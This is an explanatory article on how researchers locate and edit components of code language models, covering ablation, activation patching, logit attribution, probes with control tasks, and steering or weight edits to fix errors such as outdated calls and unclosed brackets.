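# Locating and editing individual components of code language models

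## What are the parts of a code model, and what does it mean to edit one?

A code language model is a language model trained wholly or partly on source code. It writes programs one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. Nearly all of these models are transformers, in which a stack of similar layers turns the text so far into a score for every possible next token. The layers contain many thousands of small parts, called components. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out which components produce a given behaviour, such as closing a bracket or calling a library function in an outdated way. Some researchers then change those components to try to correct a fault without retraining the model.

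A fault in a model matters more than a fault in one program, because it recurs in every tool built on the model. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Python function `wait_for`, which once accepted a parameter named `loop`. A later release removed the parameter, but a model that learned the old version still includes it in calls, and the code fails. The makers of each tool could work around this separately, whereas a correction inside the model would reach every tool at once. Any damage done by the correction would also reach every tool.

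### From a line of Python to the next token

Suppose the model has to continue the line `await wait_for(task, 5`. The token `)` closes the call correctly, while `,` lets the model add another argument, such as the obsolete one.

The model cuts the line into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual description of what happens next. Every token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer computes a vector from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far.

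A layer has a feed-forward block and an attention block, which consists of attention heads that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. At position i, a head adds the sum of a(i,j) · x(j) · W over all positions j up to i. Here x(j) is the residual stream at position j, the weights a(i,j) set how much the head takes from each position, and the fixed matrix W sets what it copies and in what form. In the example, a useful head would attend to the bracket that is still open. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found a similar head in CodeLlama-7b, a code model from Meta. On short print statements that needed one to four closing brackets, this head attended mainly to the first function name whose bracket was still open. Its output alone favoured the right token almost every time, and the full model averaged 96% accuracy.

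The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons compares the residual stream with a pattern of its own, which gives a single number, the activation m. The neuron then adds a fixed vector v, its write vector, scaled by that number. The output of the whole block is therefore

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses this form to examine which tokens each neuron promotes. A neuron's write vector stays the same for every input, and only its activation changes. The activation can be negative, which reverses the neuron's effect. Rai and colleagues describe a CodeLlama neuron whose write vector promotes the tokens for three and four closing brackets and demotes the token for one. Its activation averaged 1.29 when the code needed four brackets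 and −1.04 when it needed one, so the neuron helped in both cases.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final residual stream by an output matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum and matrix multiplication distributes over sums, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each head, one for each feed-forward block and one for the original token (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Each feed-forward term can be split further into one term per neuron.

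### Removing one neuron

The logit difference, which is the score for one token minus the score for another, is the useful measure when a model chooses between two tokens. Anything that raises both scores equally cancels out, and the difference alone determines how many times likelier one token is than the other.

In a toy example, a model assigns ")" a logit 1.0 higher than ",", which makes ")" about 2.7 times as likely. One neuron has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit difference.

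- The neuron contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.
- Without it, the lead is 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5.

The model now writes the comma. Removing a component's contribution in this way is called ablation, and the choice of method can decide the result. Setting the activation to zero gives a lead of −0.5. Another common method sets the activation to its average over ordinary code. If that average were 2, the neuron would still contribute 1.0, the lead would be 0.5, and the model would still close the bracket.

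The subtraction covers only the neuron's direct path to the output. In a real model, later layers also read what the neuron wrote, and their outputs change as a result. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents an extreme case in a four-layer model, where later components erase what earlier ones wrote. Adding up direct contributions then credits a component with an effect that never reaches the output. A proper ablation therefore changes the activation and reruns the rest of the model. Gu and colleagues face the same problem when they alter neurons. Their calculation is only approximate, so they rerun the altered model and correct it again, for up to ten rounds.

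### Layers, heads, neurons and directions

"Component" can refer to things of very different sizes. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers, 144 attention heads and about 36,000 feed-forward neurons. CodeLlama-7b has 1,024 heads and, according to Rai and colleagues, 131,072 neurons. That neuron count is probably too low, because their figure for the smallest GPT-2 is a quarter of the number implied by Geva and colleagues' description. Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) report in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models* that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical code model's parameters.

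A direction is a vector in the space of activations, not a unit of the network like a layer, head or neuron. Some property of the code varies along it, such as whether the code is safe or vulnerable, and it need not correspond to any single neuron. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that models represent more properties than they have neurons by giving the properties nearly perpendicular directions. As a result, one neuron often responds to several unrelated properties. Sparse autoencoders are networks meant to separate these properties by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few learned features.

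Whether an intervention works can depend on the size of the component. Rai and colleagues multiplied the outputs of selected components by a factor between 1.1 and 2. In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five attention heads raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on code that needed three closing brackets, while amplifying sixty neurons did not improve it.

### Information, cause and repair

Three claims about a component are easily confused. The first is that the component contains information about some property of the code, which means that a probe, a small classifier trained on the component's activations, can predict that property. The second is that the component causes a behaviour, which means that the output changes when someone ablates the component or replaces its activation with one from a different run (activation patching). The third is that changing the component repairs the behaviour. Each claim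 needs its own experiment, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) tested whether the attention heads that encode information about a security flaw also influence the model's preference for safe code. They studied five kinds of flaw in Python, training a probe on every attention head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell safe code from vulnerable code. They then set each of the 256 heads with the most accurate probes to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the safe version changed. Probe accuracy and causal effect were almost uncorrelated, with rank correlations no larger than 0.072 in absolute value. Depending on the flaw, the head with the largest causal effect ranked between 65th and 250th by probe accuracy. Yan and Yao did not zero the other 768 heads, so the correlation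 over the whole model could be higher.

Haider and colleagues looked for neurons that respond strongly to code using numpy, a numerical library, and switched them off in two code models. Accuracy on numpy code fell noticeably, with little loss elsewhere. They present this as a demonstration that such knowledge can be edited. The result is good evidence that the neurons contribute to numpy code, but it doesn't show that editing them can correct a model's mistakes. Switching neurons off only removes knowledge, and correcting a model that calls an outdated function requires replacing that call with the new one.

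Amplifying a component that matters to a task can make the model worse at that task. In GPT-2 Medium, Rai and colleagues raised accuracy on the four-bracket task to about 100% by amplifying ten heads that act directly on the output. When they also amplified five heads that activation patching had identified as important but that act at earlier positions, accuracy dropped to 4%. A successful repair also does not show which component was at fault. In Pythia-6.9b, amplifying either of two sets of four heads raised accuracy to about 100%, although the sets had no heads in common.

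### Three kinds of edit

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model generates, and leaves the weights unchanged:

x becomes x + αv

Here x is the activation at the chosen place, v is the direction and α is the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples of the wanted behaviour minus the average on examples of the unwanted behaviour. Suppose a faulty model has a lead of −0.5 for ")" over ",", and each unit of v adds 0.5 to the lead. With α = 3, the lead becomes 1.0 and the model closes the bracket. The arithmetic is the same as for the neuron, except that a neuron's activation depends on the input code, while α is usually constant. A basic steering vector therefore adds the same amount even at tokens that need no correction.

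A weight edit is a lasting change to selected parameters, computed to fix one fault. In the same faulty model, suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 at the failing token. If an editor changes the neuron's write vector so that it adds a further 0.5 to the lead per unit of activation, the lead again rises to 1.0. The change has an effect only when the neuron is active, which limits the damage if the neuron is rarely active on other code. Some methods find the new values by solving equations, without a training loop.

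Replacement swaps a whole component for another, such as the corresponding part of a stronger model. The new component must output vectors that the surrounding layers can use, which a component from a separately trained model may fail to do.

The alternatives to all three are more familiar.

| Method | What changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions in the input | One request |
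| Retrieval | The input, with current documentation added | One request |
| Steering | Activations during generation | As long as the vector is added |
| Weight edit | Selected parameters | Until the next change to them |
| Replacement | A whole component | Until the next change to it |
| Fine-tuning | Many parameters, or a small added set, through further training | Until the next change to them |

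Editing does not always beat these alternatives. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared prompting with steering on personality, sentiment and features of language. Prompting was better overall, although steering matched or beat it for the broadest goals and fell further behind as the goals became more specific. According to Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, this is likely because a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, and common steering methods do not reproduce this pattern. Their method estimates a separate strength for each token and compares favourably with prompting on two of their three benchmarks.

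None of this evidence is about code. For security flaws, Yan and Yao report that their best steering method beat both prompting and fine-tuning, so the ranking of methods may depend on the task. Gu and colleagues left retrieval out of their experiments because it does not change the model, so they did not test whether editing the model to fix an outdated call works better than supplying the current documentation. For a single tool, retrieval may well be simpler.

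### Teacher forcing and Pass@1

A logit difference only makes sense at a particular position in a particular text, so researchers often use teacher forcing. They fix the answer in advance and score the model on each token of the answer, always supplying the correct preceding tokens. Yan and Yao used this method to measure the effect of ablating a head, comparing the model's scores on a safe program and a vulnerable one.

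Teacher forcing is precise, but it overstates how well an edited model performs, because an early mistake can never affect later tokens. If a model gets each token of a 20-token answer right 95% of the time, it scores 95% under teacher forcing. If it writes the answer itself and any wrong token ruins the answer, it succeeds about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found a similar gap for edits that correct factual answers. Earlier work had reported success rates of about 96%, but the average under realistic conditions was 38.5%. The two main causes were teacher forcing and cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer, which hid later errors. Gu and colleagues allow for the difference by requiring the right token to lead by 5 logits under teacher forcing, since a narrow lead could disappear when the model writes freely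 from a differently worded prompt.

Code can be tested more directly, by running it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, argued for this because many different programs can do the same job, so similarity to a reference solution is a poor guide to correctness. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. Codex, the OpenAI model they introduced, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred.

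Pass@1 is coarse on a benchmark of this size, where one problem changes the score by 0.6 percentage points. After Rai and colleagues amplified twenty heads in CodeLlama-7b, its HumanEval score fell from 30.48% to 29.87%, a difference of one problem. Pass@1 also measures only what the tests check. A function can pass every test and still let an attacker read private files, so Yan and Yao used the code analyser CodeQL to look for vulnerabilities.

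## How does activation patching find the parts behind a piece of code?

Ablation can show that a component matters to an output, but not which property of the code the component responds to. For example, removing a head might make the model get a closing bracket wrong because the head tracks open brackets, or only because it detects that the text is Python. Activation patching distinguishes these cases by comparing two nearly identical prompts. A researcher copies one component's activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on the other, and measures how much the output changes.

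### Copying an activation between two runs

The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, differ in one detail and need different next tokens. CodeLlama usually writes two closing brackets as a single token, so this pair would work:

| | Prompt | Correct next token |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | `print(str(7` | `))` |
| Corrupted | `print(str,7` | `)` |

Both prompts are the start of valid Python, and they differ only in the fourth token, which is a bracket in one and a comma in the other. The "clean" prompt is the one whose behaviour the researcher wants to explain, and the "corrupted" prompt is the comparison.

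Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save the activations and the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved clean one and let the later layers recompute.

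The usual measure is the share of the gap between the first two runs that the third run closes:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term is a logit difference, here the score for `))` minus the score for `)`. Suppose it is 3 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, and that patching one head brings it to 0. Recovery is (0 + 2) / (3 + 2), or 40%. A component with no effect scores 0%, and one that fully restores the clean preference scores 100%. Scores can also be negative, or exceed 100% when a patch overshoots. They become unreliable when the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is small. If the gap is only 0.05 logits, a patch that moves the output by 0.04 scores 80% even though it barely changes the output.

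The researcher repeats the third run for every component and token position of interest. Positions before the fourth token don't need patching, because the model processes tokens from left to right and its activations there are identical in both runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends starting with the whole residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to heads or neurons. The last step is path patching, in which the copied activation reaches only one later component, to show whether two components are directly connected.

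What the method can find depends on the choice of prompts. A component that recognises Python has much the same activation in both bracket prompts, so copying it changes nothing and the search leaves it out, as intended. A badly chosen pair can hide relevant components in the same way. For example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and found a circuit that includes three "name mover" heads, which copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda made the corrupted prompt by changing the second "John", patching single heads detected at most one of the three, but nearly every version of the method found all three when they changed the two names in the first clause instead.

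Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors, so they don't have to find a matching token. But noise can disrupt more than the intended detail. On the same task, the name movers normally gave the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they gave 0.26 to the correct name and 0.21 to the wrong one. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping tokens where possible.

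### Copying in the other direction

Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests which of them are enough to restore a behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests which ones the behaviour depends on. The results can differ completely. Imagine two heads that feed a neuron promoting `))`:

| How the heads combine | One clean head copied into the corrupted run | One corrupted head copied into the clean run |
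|---|---|---|
| The neuron needs both heads | No effect | Breaks the behaviour |
| Either head is enough | Restores the behaviour | No effect |

Each direction of patching misses heads that the other finds. Copying in the neuron's clean activation would restore the behaviour in both cases, because that activation already reflects clean signals from both heads. A late component can therefore score 100% even when earlier ones did most of the computation.

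Ablation works the same way, but replaces the activation with zeros or an average instead of an activation from another prompt. Zero has no special meaning inside a model, and zeroing a head also removes any constant part of its output that later layers depend on. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, but prefer patching to either in most situations, partly because a real activation from a similar prompt is less likely to push the model into an unfamiliar state. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair exists, as is often the case with real code.

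### Direct logit attribution and the closing bracket

Patching is slow because every patch needs its own run of the model, so researchers often rank the components with a faster estimate first and patch only the most promising ones.

Direct logit attribution needs only one run of the model. It adjusts a component's output for the final normalisation, then multiplies it by the model's output matrix to get the component's direct contribution to each logit. This doesn't measure a causal effect, because nothing in the run is changed. Later layers may build on the component's output or erase it, as in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*.

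Miller, Rai and Yao (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion*, used this method to study closing brackets in CodeLlama-7b. They wrote 168 prompts, each with a comment such as "print a string 12" followed by a `print` line missing its closing brackets. The comment ruled out other continuations, such as more digits. The model was right on all 56 prompts that needed two brackets, 76.2% of the 84 that needed three and all 28 that needed four. The lower accuracy for three probably reflects longer lines, since every failed prompt had nine to eleven opening brackets and no four-bracket prompt had more than eight.

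The first step was to use the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the residual stream after each layer. On the median two-bracket prompt, the correct token became the top prediction at layer 25 of 32. With three or four brackets, it became the top prediction only in the final layers.

Two heads stood out, and both attended mainly to the innermost function call that was still open. Head 0 in layer 30 favoured the correct number of brackets in all three tasks. Head 24 in layer 27 promoted two brackets whatever the line needed, so it helped on prompts that needed two and hurt on those that needed three or four. The comparison token always had one bracket too few, so the head's negative score on four-bracket prompts means it also raised `)))` more than `))))`. A simple preference for two brackets would not explain this.

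Miller and colleagues did not patch or ablate either head, so they identified the heads only as candidate causes. They left suppressing the unhelpful head to future work. Rai and colleagues later tried to correct bracket errors by amplifying helpful heads instead.

### Attribution patching

Direct logit attribution ignores indirect effects. Attribution patching includes them by estimating what a real patch would do. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the logit difference changes when an activation changes slightly:

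estimated change = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient

If a neuron's activation is 1 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, and the gradient is 0.5, the estimate is (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5 logits. That would be 30% of the 5-logit gap in the bracket example.

One backward pass supplies the gradients for every component, so the whole search takes only that pass and two ordinary runs. Nanda estimates in *Attribution Patching* that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. On the John and Mary task, the gradient-based estimates were close to the results of real patching for head outputs. They were poor for the full residual stream and the first feed-forward block, where a patch changes too much for a straight-line approximation to hold.

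Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two ways the method misses important components. One occurs when attention is saturated, meaning a head already gives nearly all its weight to one position. Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first scores 8 higher than the second. The first then has an attention weight of 0.9997, and the gradient is almost zero. If a patch changes the score difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.003. Recomputing the attention weights exactly, and using the gradient only for the later steps, fixes this.

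The other failure occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. For example, a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9 add up to 0.1. If the indirect effect is estimated as −0.99, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the sizes of the resulting estimates.

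They then patch the highest-ranked components directly and remove any that the estimate overrated. This check can miss components that the estimate ranked too low, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how much the search could have missed.

### Backup components

Removing a component can have little effect even when the component is important. In GPT-2 small, ablating a name mover head causes other heads in later layers to do more of the same job. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

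According to Heimersheim and Nanda, that work found that the backup replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that adds 2 logits would appear to add only 0.6 when ablated, because later components would supply the other 1.4. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary training text. Compensation was usually incomplete and varied widely between prompts. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, which would make a helpful head look harmful.

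Researchers can respond by patching or ablating several components together, but the joint effect is not the sum of the separate effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched five neighbouring feed-forward layers at once in a test of factual recall, the peak effect was 1.75 times the sum of the five single-layer effects. There is therefore no simple way to divide a group's score among its components.

### When a name contradicts the code

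*A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) uses patching to study what happens when code does one thing and its name or comment suggests another. The study uses 45 sets of three short Python snippets. In the first snippet of each set, the words match the code. For example, a function described as testing for even numbers checks for a remainder of 0. The second snippet changes "even" to "odd" in the description, while the third instead changes the 0 to 1 in the code. For all the models, each replacement has the same number of tokens as the original, so token positions line up across the three snippets.

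Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, including CodeLlama-7B-Python, predicted each snippet's output. They were right on 73% to 89% of the matching snippets but only 33% to 64% of the conflicting ones. Many of the wrong answers were the ones the misleading words implied. These rates do not measure how often misleading names cause errors in everyday code, because a pair of snippets entered the dataset only if it misled at least one of the models.

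Abdelsalam and colleagues then patched the residual stream at each layer and token position, in both directions. Recovery peaked at three kinds of place:

| Place | Typical layer of the peak | Median best recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or code | About 2 | 1.01 |
| Tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows are less informative than they look. If the prompts differ in one place, copying the whole residual stream there before the first layer makes the two runs identical, so recovery has to be 100%. Copying it at the last token after the final layer must also give 100%, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Nanda makes this point about the John and Mary task, where the useful finding was how the information moved between those two points.

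In the Python study, some of the information about the changed word passed through a few intermediate tokens, such as the `0` in the test for even numbers in Qwen2.5-7B. The median run had one such token, and the mean was 3.67. The figure of 0.52 probably overstates their importance, because it covers only tokens with a recovery of at least 0.3 and uses the best layer for each.

The pattern also appeared when the models wrote unit tests, which are small programs that check a function's output. Conflicts reduced the share of correct checks by 18.5 to 43.9 percentage points. In this task, the information also passed through tokens that the model had just written in the unfinished check, peaking around layers 11 to 13.

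The study narrows the search to certain layers and tokens, but it doesn't identify individual heads or neurons, because the residual stream at layer 10 contains the combined output of everything before it.

### Repeated completions in real Java code

Matched pairs are hard to find in real code. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) did not use them in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*. They used a parser to find recurring situations in real Java files, such as a missing variable name, text string, operator, closing bracket or line ending. They tested StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters on files outside the models' training data.

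For each task, they took 10,000 completions, half of them correct, and recorded which tokens each head attended to. An image-recognition network grouped these attention patterns into clusters, and a classifier used the clusters to predict whether a completion was correct. Its accuracy ranged from 55% to 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and was highest for line endings.

To test for a causal effect, they also ablated heads by setting their outputs to zero. They ranked the heads by their influence on the classifier, removed between 1 and 800 of them, and tested 1,000 completions that the model had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. In the best case, on line endings in the 15-billion-parameter model, the number of correct completions rose by 271, or 13.6% of the 2,000. The best gain on text strings was 112. When they removed too many heads, the model got all 2,000 completions wrong.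 For line endings in the smallest model, which has 720 heads, this happened after 200 or 400 removals, depending on which end of the ranking they started from.

The gain of 271 is the best result over many settings, on a test set where half the answers started out wrong. When a model is usually right, removing heads can fix fewer errors and break more correct answers. The ranking is also weak evidence of what each head does, since accuracy could rise whether the researchers removed heads the classifier associated with correct answers or with errors. Katzy and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that removing a few heads ends competition between circuits that can each do the task, and that the collapse comes when the last of these circuits breaks. Because they used zero ablation, some of the damage may come from putting the model in an unfamiliar state.

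### What partial recovery establishes

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Loop Control-Flow Generation* (ICML 2026) combines direct logit attribution with patching to study how Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, predicts the Python keywords `break`, which ends a loop, and `continue`, which skips to the loop's next iteration. The researchers ranked the attention heads by direct logit attribution and patched the top five together on 100 randomly paired prompts. The five heads recovered 25.4% of the gap for `break` (95% confidence interval 15.3% to 34.1%), but recovery for `continue` was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

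The `break` result is good evidence that the five heads carry some of the information that separates the two kinds of prompt, and that the model uses it. The interval is far from zero, and an intervention produced the change. The result doesn't show that the heads make up a quarter of the circuit. Their share could look smaller than it is if the model has backup components or components that need several inputs at once, and their score also includes the effects of earlier components.

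A recovery of 25% may also leave the model's answer unchanged. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong tokens is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. Recovering 25.4% of the gap raises the difference from −4 to about −2. The model still writes the wrong keyword, because the wrong token is still 7 times as likely as the right one, down from 55 times.

Even a higher score can have an uninteresting cause. In the same example, a patch that wiped out all the model's preferences would bring the difference to 0 and score 50%. Nanda warns about this, and Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. In the `continue` experiment, for instance, the small movement came from the logit of the rival, `break`, and not from that of `continue`.

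The researchers conclude that the two keywords depend on different mechanisms. That may be right, but the difference could also come from how the heads were ranked. Direct logit attribution gives higher scores to heads that write directly to the output. If `continue` depends on feed-forward neurons, or on heads that act through later layers, the top five might have missed the most important components. A search by attribution patching could help decide between these explanations.

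According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the case for a circuit is stronger when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used in the search. A further test is whether the intervention changes what the model writes when it generates freely. *Function vectors as a model diffing tool* reports an exploratory experiment on medical advice in which an intervention cut a model's preference for safe answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of the 15 answers the model then wrote were still safe.

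Repairing a model's error is harder than recovering the correct output with patching, because patching copies the right activation from a clean run, in which the model had the right prompt. When a programmer asks for new code, there is no clean run to copy from, so an edit has to supply the missing value another way.

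## What can a probe tell about where a model holds facts about code?

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of code from a model's activations. It needs only labelled examples, whereas activation patching works best with closely matched prompts, which are hard to build for many properties, such as whether a forty-line function is correct. If the probe can predict the property for new code, the activations contain information about it, but the model may not use that information.

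### Training a linear probe

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ turns the score w·x + b into a probability between 0 and 1. If x = (2, −1), w = (1, 0.5) and b = −0.5, the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 and the probability is about 0.73. For a property with several possible values, the probe has one set of weights for each, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

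To find out where a model represents the type of a variable, a researcher could run the model on thousands of code snippets, save the activations at one layer, and label each variable with a type checker. Training then adjusts the probe's parameters, w and b, until its predictions fit the labels, while the model's weights stay fixed. The researcher tests the probe on unseen code and repeats the process for every layer, or for the output of every attention head.

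With so many probes, some will score well by luck. If 1,024 independent probes guess at random on 100 balanced examples, the best of them will score about 66%. Researchers should therefore choose the best layer or head on one set of examples and report its accuracy on another.

The usual way to make a steering vector is to subtract one average activation from another. The resulting direction, called the mean difference, can also be used to read a property, and it needs no training.

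### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. Suppose it has to label each word as a noun, verb and so on. If the activation reveals which word is present, a large probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Because the labels have no linguistic meaning, this probe can succeed only by memorising them. The gap between the two accuracies is called selectivity. On ELMo, an early language model, very different probes had almost the same accuracy on the real task:

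| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Control tasks can also change which layer appears to hold a fact. The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. The first layer may have had the higher accuracy only because the probe could identify words more easily from it.

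The method assumes that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompting approach, which uses learned prompts instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random labels, making it the least selective method tested by this measure, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite.

High selectivity also does not prove that the probe has found the intended property, although a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interprets it that way. If the vulnerable functions in a dataset are usually shorter than the safe ones, a probe can predict vulnerability from length. Randomizing the labels breaks their link to length as well as to vulnerability, so selectivity stays high. A better control keeps the suspected shortcut and removes everything else. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden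 States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studied a property that varied with position in the text, so one of its controls shuffled labels only among examples at the same position.

### Syntax trees

An abstract syntax tree shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another. In *AST-Probe*, Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022) tested whether a probe could recover the whole tree from a model's activations. They first converted each tree into lists of numbers and labels. In the code `x = 1` followed by `break`, the tokens `=` and `1` join at height 1, `x` joins them at height 2, and `break` joins at height 3. The heights between neighbouring tokens are then 2, 1 and 3, and splitting the tokens at the largest number first rebuilds the tree's shape. Two more lists hold the names of the nodes.

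The probe projected the activations onto a small set of directions and predicted these lists from the result. It recovered syntactic information from all five models, in Python, JavaScript and Go, and the middle layers held the most. Only a small fraction of the available directions were necessary. One of the models, RoBERTa, was trained mainly on English text, so some of this structure may be recoverable without much training on code.

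### What a program does when it runs

The effect of running a program, unlike its syntax, isn't visible in the text. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) looked for information about that effect in a small model that they trained from scratch. The training data contained 500,000 programs that moved a robot around a grid with five commands, such as `move` and `turnRight`. Each program came with five examples of the grid before and after the run, but never the steps between. The trained model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

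As the model wrote each command, probes predicted the robot's direction, its position and whether an obstacle was in front of it. But the activations might contain only a record of the commands, from which the probe learns to work out the robot's movements. Random labels can't test this, because they destroy the structure of the program. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands meant, recalculated the robot's movements, and trained new probes on the same activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, probes should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones.

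| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Each score combines the accuracies for the three facts about the robot. The real meanings were always easier to recover than the altered ones, which is good evidence that the model represented something about the robot's state. But the largest probe kept most of its score when the meanings were altered, so 82.3 greatly overstates how much it read directly from the model. The gap between the real and altered scores could also understate how much the model represented, since a probe can convert the real state into the altered one, especially when only left and right are swapped.

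Evidence that the model also represented future states is weaker. The largest probe scored 77.3 for the state two commands ahead, compared with 75.6 for a baseline that assumed the true current state wouldn't change. For one command ahead, the baseline scored higher than the probe, 83.9 to 79.2. The experiment also can't show which layer held the information, because Jin and Rinard averaged the activations over all layers.

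Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, probed five models for the roles that variables play in ordinary programs, such as adding up a total or keeping the best value found so far. The models had between 2 and 12 billion parameters, and the dataset has 126,926 real files in five languages. Given two similar variables, only one of which had a certain role, the probes ranked that one higher about 91% of the time.

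They then tested whether the probes relied on shortcuts. Replacing the variables' names with neutral ones lowered the score by at most 1.7 points, so the probes did not depend much on names like `total`. In a second test, they edited the code so that a variable lost its role. The probes scored the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier that saw only the text, so they did respond to the change in behaviour. But the response was often too small to change the classification. With a fixed cut-off, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables.

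The probes read a variable's role best at the end of the statement that defined it, where they ranked the original and edited versions correctly 79% to 92% of the time. At the variable's own name, they did little better than chance, at 50% to 59%. This makes sense because the model processes code from left to right, so at `total` in `total += price` it has not yet reached the addition.

### Whether an answer is correct

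In *Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations*, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of five code models to predict whether a model's program would pass its tests. The probes had two hidden layers, so the results don't show that correctness lies along a single direction. In the main experiment, the probe used the last layer's activation at the last token of the answer.

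On new tasks from the same benchmark, the probe's accuracy was 73% to 79%. A classifier based on CodeT5+, which saw only the finished code, reached 66% to 70%. The activations therefore seem to contain useful information that this classifier could not get from the code.

Other results are less impressive when compared with always guessing the same answer. When the probes were trained on the MBPP benchmark and tested on HumanEval, their accuracy fell to between 56% and 69%. The lowest figure was for Magicoder, which had solved 73% of its HumanEval attempts, so always predicting "correct" would have been 73% accurate. On tasks from larger projects, the probes scored 75% to 86%, but always predicting failure would have done about as well, because 75% to 88% of the programs failed, depending on the model.

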